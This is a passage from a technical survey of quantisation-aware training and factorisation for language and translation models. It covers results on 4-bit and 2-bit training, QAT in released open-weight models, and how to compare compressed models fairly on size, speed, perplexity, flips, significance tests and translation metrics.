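| Base, French | 38.34 | 38.30 | 38.41 | 35.02 | 37.07 | 1.59 |
| Big, German | 27.13 | 26.55 | 26.96 | 24.86 | 26.76 | 10.22 |
| Big, French | 40.54 | 39.78 | 40.25 | 37.92 | 39.59 | 2.81 |

At 8 bits the two methods differ by less than half a point, which is within the variation between training runs. At 6 bits quantisation-aware training (QAT) scores 1.7 to 2.1 points higher. QAT fails at 4 bits, but the 4-bit format tested is much harsher than the weight-only 4-bit formats that preserved translation quality in the WMT contests. QAT took about twice as long as ordinary training.

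Kaden, Le Scao and Olivier (2019, *In-Training Matrix Factorization for Parameter-Frugal Neural Machine Translation*) replaced the embedding table and the output matrix of a small transformer, each with the product of two thinner matrices, before training began. The unfactorised model scored 25.95 BLEU on English-to-German translation.

| Size reduction | Compression ratio | Factorised from the start | Smallest weights removed |
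|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.4 | 26.11 | 25.67 |
| 51% | 2.0 | 25.55 | 23.15 |

Halving the model's size lowered the score by 0.4 points with factorisation and by 2.8 with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Factorisation also scored much higher than narrowing the embeddings to the inner size of the factors, which gave 23.88 with 128 numbers per word and 20.01 with 64.

These results do not show that a developer should factorise before training rather than after it. When Kaden and colleagues reduced the model by 22% across all layer types, factorising from the start gave 26.12, and factorising a trained model and retraining it gave 26.44, though the second had more training. Factorising from the start had a clearer benefit for speed. A model half the size left room for batches twice as large, and training converged about 20% sooner. The dataset had only about 153,000 sentence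 pairs, and the team suspects that factorisation helped by limiting overfitting, an advantage that would shrink with more data. Most of the reduction in size came from the embedding and output tables, which make up a much smaller part of current large models.

### Training at 4 bits and below

Recent QAT methods improve the gradient, the grid or both. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the method used in the optimiser comparison, rotates the weights and activations to spread out outliers, then chooses the grid that would minimise squared error for a bell-shaped distribution. Values beyond the ends of this grid can have large errors, which make their gradients unreliable. QuEST therefore sets the gradient to zero for any rotated value whose error exceeds half a rounding step. Rotating the gradient back mixes its values, so every weight still receives some gradient.

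One study trained models with 30 to 800 million weights, rounding both weights and activations, and estimated how many full-precision weights each low-precision weight is worth. Dividing this estimate by the storage each low-precision weight needs shows which precision makes the best use of a fixed number of bytes.

| Bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth in full-precision weights | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
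| Worth per 16 bits of storage | 0.32 | 1.28 | 2.29 | 2.80 | 2.04 | 1.00 |

Four bits is the best precision here, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found it to be around 8 bits for QAT. Vlassis and colleagues estimated 0.863 rather than 0.70 for QuEST with the same optimiser and less data per weight, so the method alone does not determine the value. The advantage at equal file size also does not account for training computation. Panferov and colleagues gave each model 100 tokens per weight, so a 4-bit model with the same file size as a 16-bit one had four times the weights and four times the tokens, and took about 16 times the computation to train.

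If only the weights are rounded, even fewer bits can work better. QuEST models then did best for their size at 2 bits. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *ParetoQ* by applying QAT to finished models. Their 2-bit model with 1 billion weights had a smaller file than a 4-bit model with 600 million weights and was 1.8 points more accurate.

ParetoQ learns the rounding step during training and changes the grid at very low bit widths. A usual 2-bit grid has the levels −2, −1, 0 and 1, with only one positive level. ParetoQ uses −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which gives up zero for balance. On Llama 3-8B at 2 bits, the results on five multiple-choice tests were:

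| Method | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | – | 74.6 |
| GPTQ | PTQ | 35.9 |
| AQLM | PTQ with a table of weight groups | 64.1 |
| EfficientQAT | QAT | 65.5 |
| ParetoQ | QAT | 71.2 |

Even with the best method in the table, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.15 to 8.0, a rise in loss of 0.26. ParetoQ does not round the embedding and output tables, which hold about an eighth of this model's weights. If they stay at 16 bits, the compression ratio is about 4 instead of 8.

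The amount of retraining also depends on bit width. Models at 3 and 4 bits came close to full accuracy after about 10 billion tokens, while those at 2 bits or below stopped improving after about 30 billion without fully recovering. QAT changed the weights by 10–20% at 3 and 4 bits and by about 40% at 2 bits or below. Liu and colleagues infer that QAT makes small corrections to the existing network at the higher bit widths, but has to build new internal representations at the lower ones.

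QUASAR refits the grid at every training step. For each group of weights, it tries 15 ranges, from the full range down to 30% of it, and rounds the weights on each. It then chooses the range, step and offset that minimise

Σ hᵢ(rᵢ − wᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the running average of the squared gradient that Adam already keeps. This average stands in for the diagonal of the Hessian, so the method rounds most accurately the weights that affect the loss most. At 2 bits, average accuracy was up to 13.3 points higher than with the best competing QAT method that Counathe and colleagues tested. The choice of grid evidently matters a great deal at this width.

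### How much of the training should include rounding

A developer with a fixed number of training tokens can divide them between ordinary training and QAT. The network needs enough QAT to adapt to rounding, but training longer than necessary this way exposes it to more inaccurate gradients. Liu and colleagues tried several divisions of 100 billion tokens on a model with 125 million weights. At nearly every bit width, accuracy was highest when about 10% of the tokens went to QAT.

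Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, dispute that this share is fixed. From runs at several sizes, bit widths and training lengths, they estimate the best share as

f = e^(−6.73/ln S), with S = 8D/(N·B)

where D is the total number of tokens, N the number of weights and B the number of bits. S is therefore the number of tokens per byte of the quantised model. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives these shares:

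| Total tokens | Best QAT share, 4 bits | Best QAT share, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 23% | 28% |
| 500 billion | 38% | 41% |
| 5 trillion | 48% | 51% |

The formula's prediction is off by 9 percentage points on average from the best share found in the experiments. The experiments reached as many tokens per weight as the last row only with much smaller models. The formula's prediction for ParetoQ's experiment, 40% at 4 bits, also differs from ParetoQ's result. This could be due to different learning rates or different measures of quality, since Dremov and colleagues minimised loss and ParetoQ's figure is for accuracy.

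Choosing the wrong share of training for QAT matters mainly at very low bit widths. At 1 bit, a model trained with the best share can match one trained with 10% QAT while using about half the tokens. At 6 bits the saving is small. Under the fitted law, the best use of a fixed amount of memory also shifts towards more weights at fewer bits as the training budget grows, which may partly explain why different studies recommend different bit widths.

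Damage seems to depend much less on the amount of training data with QAT than with PTQ. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that damage at W4A4 rises by 22% when the training data grow from 10 to 100 billion tokens. The two scaling laws for PTQ predict that ten times the data more than triples the damage, though the QAT and PTQ results are for different formats. In the QAT study, damage also fell by 34% when model size rose from 74 to 594 million weights.

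Dremov's law has no such reversal, because under the law the quantised model's loss always falls when either phase of training gets longer. This is partly an assumption, since the team chose the law's form partly to avoid a penalty that grows with data and would eventually outweigh the benefit of training.

### Released models

Developers now use quantisation-aware training (QAT) in some of the largest open-weight models, mostly for the experts, which hold most of the weights. Moonshot AI used it after pretraining because long chains of reasoning often make quantisation damage worse, according to *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*.

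| Model | What is quantised | Format |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Expert weights | MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Expert weights | 4-bit integers, groups of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | Weights and activations | MXFP4 weights, 8-bit activations |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Expert weights, part of attention | MXFP4 |
| Gemma 3 | Weights | Q4_0, a 4-bit format with small groups |
| Gemma 4 | Weights | Q4_0 |
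| Gemma 4, mobile versions | Weights and activations | 2- and 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations |
| MobileLLM-Pro | Linear layers and embeddings | 4-bit integers |

The Kimi K3 entry comes from the model card in *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*. Jokar notes that gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking keep attention, embeddings and the output layer at higher precision, so part of their robustness comes from not quantising the layers where outliers do the most harm.

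*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how quantisation-aware training (QAT) fits into an existing training system. The optimiser keeps 32-bit weights, which the software rounds to 4 bits and then converts to 8 bits without further loss, so the existing 8-bit training code needs no changes. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its answers with the actual 4-bit weights, so it trains on answers produced in the same form that users will run.

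*Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) reports that about 5,000 steps of quantisation-aware training (QAT) reduced the perplexity increase caused by Q4_0 quantisation of Gemma 3 by 54%. For example, if plain rounding raised perplexity by 10%, QAT would leave a rise of 4.6%. The training taught the quantised model to reproduce the unquantised model's probabilities. Quantisation reduced the weights of the 27-billion-parameter version from 54 GB to 14.1 GB, a compression ratio of 3.8.

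Other reports are less precise. For Gemma 4, Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* states that QAT gives better quality than standard PTQ, but not how much better. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the largest model at 64 GB before quantisation and 19.2 GB after, a ratio of 3.3. Moonshot AI measured all its published Kimi K2 Thinking benchmarks at 4 bits, so users can see what performance to expect but not how much quantisation reduced it. According to the *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), the developers of MobileLLM-Pro, a small model for phones, turned to QAT because PTQ severely reduced quality. QAT at 4 bits let them reduce the file from 2.2 GB to 590 MB.

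Counathe and colleagues used QUASAR to train a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 E4B on about 600 million tokens. Its average accuracy was 1.8 points higher than that of Google's released QAT version. Its KL divergence, which measures how far its next-token probabilities are from those of the original model, was 66% lower.

### Other bit widths and factorisation

QAT makes a network robust to the grid used in training, but the earlier example shows why the network may not be robust to other grids. The stored weight hovers around 0.35, a value the network never uses during training. Rounding to a much finer grid would leave it near 0.35, which is 0.03 from the best value of 0.38, while the coarse grid's 0.4 is only 0.02 away. More bits could therefore make a QAT model worse. Starting from the rounded weights instead of the stored ones avoids this, but rounding them again to a different grid adds a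 second error to the first.

Google's release of separate Gemma 4 versions for Q4_0 and for its mobile format is consistent with this concern. However, the Quant-Noise experiments suggest that the compression simulated in training need not exactly match the compression used afterwards. Fan and colleagues prepared a network for product quantisation by setting random blocks of weights to zero, which worked about as well as applying the real errors. Adding 8-bit rounding to a network trained for product quantisation raised perplexity only from 20.7 to 21.1. But 8-bit rounding is mild, and the studies in this section mostly test each model in the format it was trained for. A harder test would be to train a model at 4 bits, quantise it to 3 bits or with different groups, and compare it with an ordinary model quantised in the same way.

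There is less reason to expect QAT to help with factorisation, because rounding makes small errors in nearly every direction, whereas truncation removes some directions completely. In the translation experiments, combining factorisation with pruning did worse than pruning alone. When Kaden and colleagues factorised a trained model and then pruned it, BLEU fell from 26.44 to 21.48 at a total size reduction of 47%, while pruning alone left 23.15 at 51%. Testing directly whether QAT helps with factorisation would take little compute, because Google has published Gemma 3's QAT weights in unquantised form. Researchers could truncate these and the original weights to the same ranks and compare the damage.

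### Cost compared with other changes to training

QAT on a finished model takes little compute relative to pretraining. For a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, the 10 billion that ParetoQ needed at 3 or 4 bits are 0.5% of the pretraining total. If the developer plans QAT from the start, it can replace ordinary training instead of adding to it, and Dremov and colleagues find that the extra compute for rounding becomes negligible with large batches. The full-precision model then gets fewer tokens, which may be why developers who release both versions use much shorter QAT phases than the formula recommends.

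A higher learning rate or a shorter decay adds no computation, using SAM for the last tenth of training adds about 10%, and Shampoo took 27% longer per step than AdamW in the largest test. These changes do not depend on a particular quantisation grid, so they suit a developer who releases weights for others to compress. When the format is known, QAT usually reduces the damage more. In the W4A4 optimiser tests, QAT removed nearly all the damage, while switching from AdamW to Shampoo removed very little.

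Developers can also change the learning-rate schedule when they use QAT. They usually finish ordinary training, including the learning-rate decay, and then raise the rate again for QAT. Dremov and colleagues instead started QAT while the learning rate was still constant and let the rate decay with the rounding already in place. They reasoned that rounding would erase many of the small adjustments made during an ordinary decay. At 4 bits, their method lowered the perplexity of a model with 816 million weights from 11.07 to 11.02. The gain is small, but the usual procedure would have needed about 13% more tokens to achieve it. The method also helped at 6 bits, but the results at 1 and 2 bits were mixed, perhaps because QAT already takes up so much of the training there.

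## What a fair comparison must hold equal

Two compressed models can swap places in a ranking if researchers change how they count model size, which uncompressed model they use for comparison, or how they measure quality.

### Counting the bytes

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. Stored at 4 bits each, with a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, they average 4.125 bits per weight and take 8.65 MB in total. Two 16-bit factors of rank r take 16,384r bytes, so they match that size at rank 528, which keeps 13% of the singular values. If the factors use 8 bits and the same kind of scales, the matching rank is 1,039.

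The table applies the three meanings that "40%" has in papers on factorisation to the same matrix.

| Label | Bits per original weight | Compression ratio | Rank of 16-bit factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of singular values kept | 12.8 | 1.25 | 1,638 |
| 40% of numbers removed | 9.6 | 1.67 | 1,228 |
| 40% of numbers kept | 6.4 | 2.5 | 819 |
| 4-bit weights with scales | 4.125 | 3.9 | 528 |

A factorised model with 40% of its numbers removed is therefore more than twice as large as the 4-bit model.

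Some methods also store parts that their labels leave out. *LoRaQ* (2026) describes SVDQuant, a 4-bit method that adds a 16-bit low-rank correction of rank 32. On the matrix above, this correction adds 0.25 bits per weight, twice as much as the scales. BitStack, a factorisation method, stores the sign of every weight separately. At one bit each, the signs take as much space as 16-bit factors of rank 128. According to *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, the signs take up more space than BitStack's factors, so quantising the factors saves little.

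Layers left at full precision usually matter more. If an eighth of a model's weights stay at 16 bits and the rest take 4.125 bits each, the average is 5.6 bits per weight and the compression ratio is 2.9 instead of 3.9.

*SVD-LLM V2* compares methods at equal memory. Factorisation alone gave a higher perplexity than 3-bit GPTQ, but removing 30% of the parameters by factorisation and then applying 4-bit GPTQ to the factors gave a lower one. The combination takes 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 bits per original weight, not counting the quantisation scales, so its advantage does not come from a larger file. This supports a similar result from Hu and colleagues, although readers could not check the sizes of the models in that comparison.

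### Smaller files can be slower

Gowda ran Gemma 3 12B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Quantising the model to 4-bit NF4 shrank the file from 23.5 to 8.4 GB but slowed the model from 4,917 to 3,190 tokens per second. In Gowda's own software, an 11.5 GB version with 8-bit weights and activations produced 6,094 tokens per second, while a 6.7 GB version with 4-bit weights produced 5,103.

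A speed comparison needs the same hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests. Suppose that, to generate one token for each user, a processor takes 8 milliseconds to read a model's 16-bit weights or 2 milliseconds to read 4-bit ones. The arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds per user. If reading and arithmetic overlap, the slower one determines the speed. With one user, the 4-bit model is four times as fast. With 200 users, the arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds and the two models are equally fast, unless converting the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits slows the 4-bit model.

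File size also doesn't fully indicate how much memory a model uses. Gowda's 6.7 GB model needed up to 9.7 GB of processor memory while it ran.

### Three ways to match the baselines

Studies that compare training recipes can match models on training tokens, loss before compression, or quality after compression. The invented losses below show how this choice can change the result.

| Recipe and tokens | Before compression | After | Rise |
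|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 billion | 2.50 | 2.66 | 0.16 |
| B, 100 billion | 2.60 | 2.70 | 0.10 |
| A, 60 billion | 2.60 | 2.67 | 0.07 |

When both recipes train on the same number of tokens, recipe B loses less quality under compression, but its compressed model is still worse than recipe A's. If the models are instead compared at equal loss before compression, recipe A loses less quality. Recipe A also needs fewer than 60 billion tokens to match recipe B's compressed model.

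Training each method on the same number of tokens reflects how developers usually plan training, but it does not equalise computation. SAM, for example, needs about twice as much computation per token as training without it. A fair comparison must also match other settings, which the comparison of NuMuon with AdamW did not do.

Comparing models with the same loss before compression, as Vlassis and colleagues did, is the best way to test whether a training recipe makes models robust for reasons other than having learnt less. But stopping the better recipe early to match the losses can leave its learning rate higher, and models tend to become more fragile as the rate decays. Giving each recipe a complete learning-rate schedule, shortened where needed to make the final losses match, avoids this problem.

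Comparing recipes at equal quality after compression shows which one needs the fewest bytes or the least training. This is the most useful comparison for someone choosing a model to run, but it does not show why one recipe does better.

### Absolute and relative loss

For models that split text into the same tokens, the absolute rise in loss is usually the best measure of damage, because it determines the percentage rise in perplexity. Dividing by the starting loss, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did, makes better models look more fragile, since a rise of 0.10 is 5% of a loss of 2.0 but 4% of a loss of 2.5. Measuring the rise in perplexity points makes worse models look more fragile. Perplexity rises by 10% both from 5 to 5.5 and from 20 to 22, but the second rise is four times as large in points.

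If two models use different tokens, their rises in loss per token are not comparable. Suppose one model's tokens average 4 bytes of text and its loss rises by 0.08 per token, while another's average 5 bytes and its loss rises by 0.09. Per byte, the rises are 0.020 and 0.018, so the ranking reverses. The relative rise in loss is useful here because token length cancels out.

A fair comparison should measure accuracy relative to the score expected from guessing. Guessing scores 25% on average on questions with four options, so a fall from 60% to 50% removes 29% of the accuracy above chance, while a fall from 30% to 25% removes all of it.

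### Changed answers behind a stable average

Perplexity can stay the same while a model's predictions change. If compression changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.5 each to 0.25 and 1, the perplexity is 2 before and after. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models token by token and found that quantisation changed the log-probabilities much as symmetric random noise would.

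Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. Six quantisers changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues call these switches flips. Gains and losses nearly balance because models tend to be less certain of their wrong answers, so small errors change wrong answers more often. On MMLU, 4-bit rounding changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong answers from Llama 2-70B's chat version. At those rates, a model that starts with 60 of 100 answers right loses 3 of them and changes about 5 wrong ones. If a third of those 5 become right, accuracy falls by only about one point.

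It is less clear whether flips matter to users. GPT-4, judging written answers, scored the 70-billion-weight model 7.43 out of 10 before 4-bit quantisation and 7.02 after, but the 13-billion-weight model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81. Dutta and colleagues attribute the smaller models' gains to noise in the judging, but the same noise could also explain part of the losses.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found that flips also occur without compression. Running Llama 3.1 8B twice with identical settings flipped 1.3% of its scores, and changing the software or hardware flipped up to 2.8%, because 16-bit arithmetic gives slightly different results when the order of operations changes. An 8-bit floating-point version flipped 8.7% with no loss of accuracy. Another version, which kept 16-bit weights but used 8 bits in attention and for stored data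 on earlier tokens, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. A flip rate therefore shows that a model's behaviour has changed, but not that the model is worse.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the most probable next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. This rate was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original's and the copy's token probabilities, averaged over the text. The median ratio between the two measures was 1.05. KL divergence was less reliable for comparing results across reports. When two altered models came from different originals and were tested on different texts, the one with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs, but the lower total variation in only 1.3%. When the original model and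 text were the same, the KL figure fell to 0.2%.

KL divergence also exaggerates improvements, because the number of changed tokens grows roughly with its square root. Compared with PTQ, QAT reduced the KL divergence of Gemma 3 models by 43% to 71%, but the number of changed tokens by only 23% to 45%. By the same rule, QUASAR's 66% lower KL divergence on Gemma 4 would mean only about 42% fewer changed tokens.

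Compression methods that change nearly the same number of tokens can affect accuracy very differently. Felicio compared two methods of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B at the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate. One lowered accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Skills that perplexity underrates

Compression can worsen perplexity without changing any multiple-choice answer, since the answer depends only on which option the model assigns the highest probability. If compression lowers the log-probabilities of two options from −10 and −12 to −12 and −14, the model still chooses the first. This is one reason the correlation between perplexity and accuracy in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another.

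Perplexity can also understate damage, which is a more serious error. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* tested four models with 4-bit activations on factual questions that they had to answer from memory. Perplexity ranked 33 of 34 pairs of settings correctly, but at the best settings, a perplexity rise of 6–16% came with a 10–23% fall in accuracy. The models mostly lost rare facts. After quantisation, a model could typically no longer answer 43–51% of the questions that only it had been able to answer, compared with 6–9% of those that every model in the study had been able to answer. Ordinary text seldom requires rare facts, so losing them barely affects perplexity.

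Models with nearly equal perplexities can also differ greatly in what they know. In the same study, rounding the activations of Llama 3.2 3B gave a perplexity of 8.84, and replacing the rounding errors with random noise gave 8.94. Of the 777 questions the original model had answered correctly, the rounded model missed 227 and the noisy one missed 506. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), one quantised model lost twelve times as many definitions of rare words as another, although their perplexity curves nearly coincided.

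Problems that take several steps are also sensitive to compression. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) reports that four models with 7 to 8 billion weights kept 86–93% of their multiple-choice accuracy at a compression ratio of 2.5, but only 12–55% of their accuracy on GSM8K. The choice of test can therefore affect how methods rank. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial tasks, GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on questions about numbers.

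### Testing on the calibration text

The Llama benchmarks showed that calibrating on WikiText-2 makes a method look better when it is tested on that text. The effect can even hide the damage completely. In *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (2026), two OPT models had lower perplexity after compression than before, even though the method had made them 30% smaller. The paper attributes this to adaptation to the test domain.

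The calibration text can matter more than the compression method. When Complete-SVD switched its calibration text from WikiText-2 to web text, Llama 2-7B's loss on WikiText-2 rose by 0.28, while the gap between SVD-LLM and AA-SVD at the same compression ratio is 0.21. A fair comparison tests on text from a different source than the calibration text, or gives every method the same calibration samples and reports results on several kinds of text.

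The random choice of samples also matters. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) drew ten separate sets of 128 passages from each of five sources, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the source from that of random sampling.

### Paired significance tests

Models being compared usually answer the same test questions, and only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. McNemar's test (1947) treats each such disagreement as a coin toss. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model attempted 67 tasks in Polish involving software tools. It completed four tasks only at 8 bits and eight only at 4 bits. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven 39% of the time, so the test detects no difference. Between 8 bits and 2 bits the split was 21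 to 1, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

Treating two models' scores as independent when both models answered the same questions can hide real losses. Suppose each model answers about half of 1,000 questions correctly, and on 10% of the questions one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.1/1,000), or 1.0 percentage point. Treating the scores as independent gives √(2 × 0.25/1,000), or 2.2 points, so a 2-point drop would look like noise.

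Detecting a small loss requires a large test. By Kübler and colleagues' formula, a test needs about 25,000 questions to detect a true drop of 0.5 points four times out of five when the flip rate is 10%. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of quantised and full-precision models are routinely too small.

Kübler and colleagues used about 25,000 questions for most models and report that their tests can detect drops as small as 0.3 points, but the evidence for that figure is weak. They combine benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time. The smallest p-value for the 0.3-point drop was 0.025.

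A statistically significant result does not prove that compression caused the loss. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 57.2% to 17.7% in a 4-bit version, probably because of a software fault, since the drop was much smaller in another program. Significance tests can show that one finished model is worse than another, but they don't account for variation between training runs, so a claim about an optimiser or schedule needs several runs of each recipe.

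### Translation metrics disagree at 4 bits

BLEU is a poor measure of small losses in translation quality because it compares wording. Suppose the reference is "The committee said on Monday that the new dose is not safe for young children". A translation that omits only the word "not" scores about 80, although it reverses the meaning. "The committee said on Monday that the new dose is unsafe for small children" keeps the meaning but scores about 66. Compression often changes wording, so BLEU can fall without any loss of meaning. It can also stay high despite a serious mistake.

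Neural metrics handle paraphrases better, but they can also miss small losses. Gowda tested this on Gemma 3 12B with 1,121 text segments from WMT's 2025 test set, comparing the original model with versions at several precisions. For each metric, he calculated the difference in score on every segment. He then drew 1,121 of these differences at random, allowing repeats, and checked which model had the better average. He repeated this 4,000 times, a method called a paired bootstrap. The table shows how often the original model had the better average.

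| Metric | 32 bits | 8-bit weights | FP8 weights and activations | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, FP8 activations | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 93.3% | 60.9% | 58.6% | 58.7% | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| XCOMET-XL | 6.8% | 13.2% | 4.2% | 35.3% | 53.2% | 10.1% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 65.4% | 55.4% | 21.0% | 98.2% | 56.0% | 99.4% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 70.1% | 70.8% | 67.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
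| chrF2 | 62.2% | 67.4% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MetricX and chrF2 consistently favour the original over the 4-bit versions, while COMET-22 and XCOMET do not. The 32-bit version should translate as well as the original, yet COMET-22 favours the original over it more strongly than over any 4-bit version. A stable COMET score at 4 bits, such as Marie and Fujita found for their largest models, is therefore weak evidence that quality is unchanged.

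Gowda also estimated how many segments each metric would need to detect a loss, using

N\* = (1.96 s / x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean difference per segment and s is its standard deviation. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2, the answer is about 1,540. For the version with 4-bit weights, MetricX needed 172 segments, while COMET-22 would need about 85,000.

Testing many metrics also produces false alarms. Across nine metrics, Gowda made 27 comparisons with the 32-bit and 8-bit versions. Three gave results below 5% or above 95%, about as many as chance would produce. A researcher who chose a metric after seeing such results could find either a loss or no loss.

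Gowda made MetricX the main metric because WMT's 2024 comparison of metrics with professional human judgements put it in the top group, and used CometKiwi-XXL as a check. ChrF2 ranked much lower, so the original model's clear advantage on that metric may partly reflect changes in wording. The WMT ranking is a sensible basis for the choice, but its human judges compared different translation systems rather than a model with its compressed version. Gowda had no human ratings of his models' outputs and does not claim that people would notice the loss in quality at 4 bits.

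Using 4-bit weights with FP8 activations added 0.077 to the MetricX error, which is less than the difference between programs running the same uncompressed model. That model had an error of 5.493 in Gowda's software and 5.407 in vLLM, a difference of 0.086. NF4 added 0.229 when both models ran in vLLM, but it would seem to add only 0.143 if the uncompressed model ran in Gowda's software instead. On the 2026 test set, which stayed hidden until after submission, the model with 4-bit weights and FP8 activations had the same MetricX error as the one with 8-bit weights, 4.128, although the paper describes the loss as present on both sets.

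In translation, testing a compressed model only on text similar to its calibration data can mislead. Gowda trained a small correction to the 4-bit model for 400 steps on news translations. The model's MetricX error fell from 4.28 to 4.12 on other texts from the same collection but rose from 5.84 to 7.23 on WMT's 2025 set, so he rejected the correction.

He submitted versions that generate four translations and keep the one that Cometoid, a small neural metric, rates highest. The paper reports that this improved MetricX on the 2025 set by 0.17 to 0.27, but its results table shows improvements of only 0.03 for the 8-bit model and 0.10 for the 4-bit one. With selection, the 4-bit model scored slightly better than the uncompressed one, 5.467 to 5.493, where lower is better. This is not a fair test of compression, because the uncompressed model had only one attempt per segment. Selection also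 cut the 4-bit model's speed from 5,131 to 1,456 tokens per second.

Metrics that work without a reference translation can be badly misleading. Vicomtech's 2026 entry with a quarter of the feed-forward units removed scored 70.7 on CometKiwi-XXL from English to Egyptian Arabic, nine points above the original model, but scored worse than the original on MetricX. Gowda and colleagues, who measured these scores, warn that such metrics can be gamed.

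### What a study should report

- The total file size in bytes, including scales, embeddings and uncompressed layers, together with peak memory use.
- Speed on named hardware and software, at a stated number of simultaneous requests.
- Training tokens, computation, learning-rate schedule and loss before compression for every model.
- Loss before and after compression, on text from a source not used for calibration.
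- Results on at least one test of factual knowledge and one of multi-step problems.
- The number of answers lost and gained, with a paired test, and several training runs if the claim concerns training.
- For translation, scores for each language pair on a main metric chosen in advance, a second metric of a different kind, and human ratings if the difference is small.
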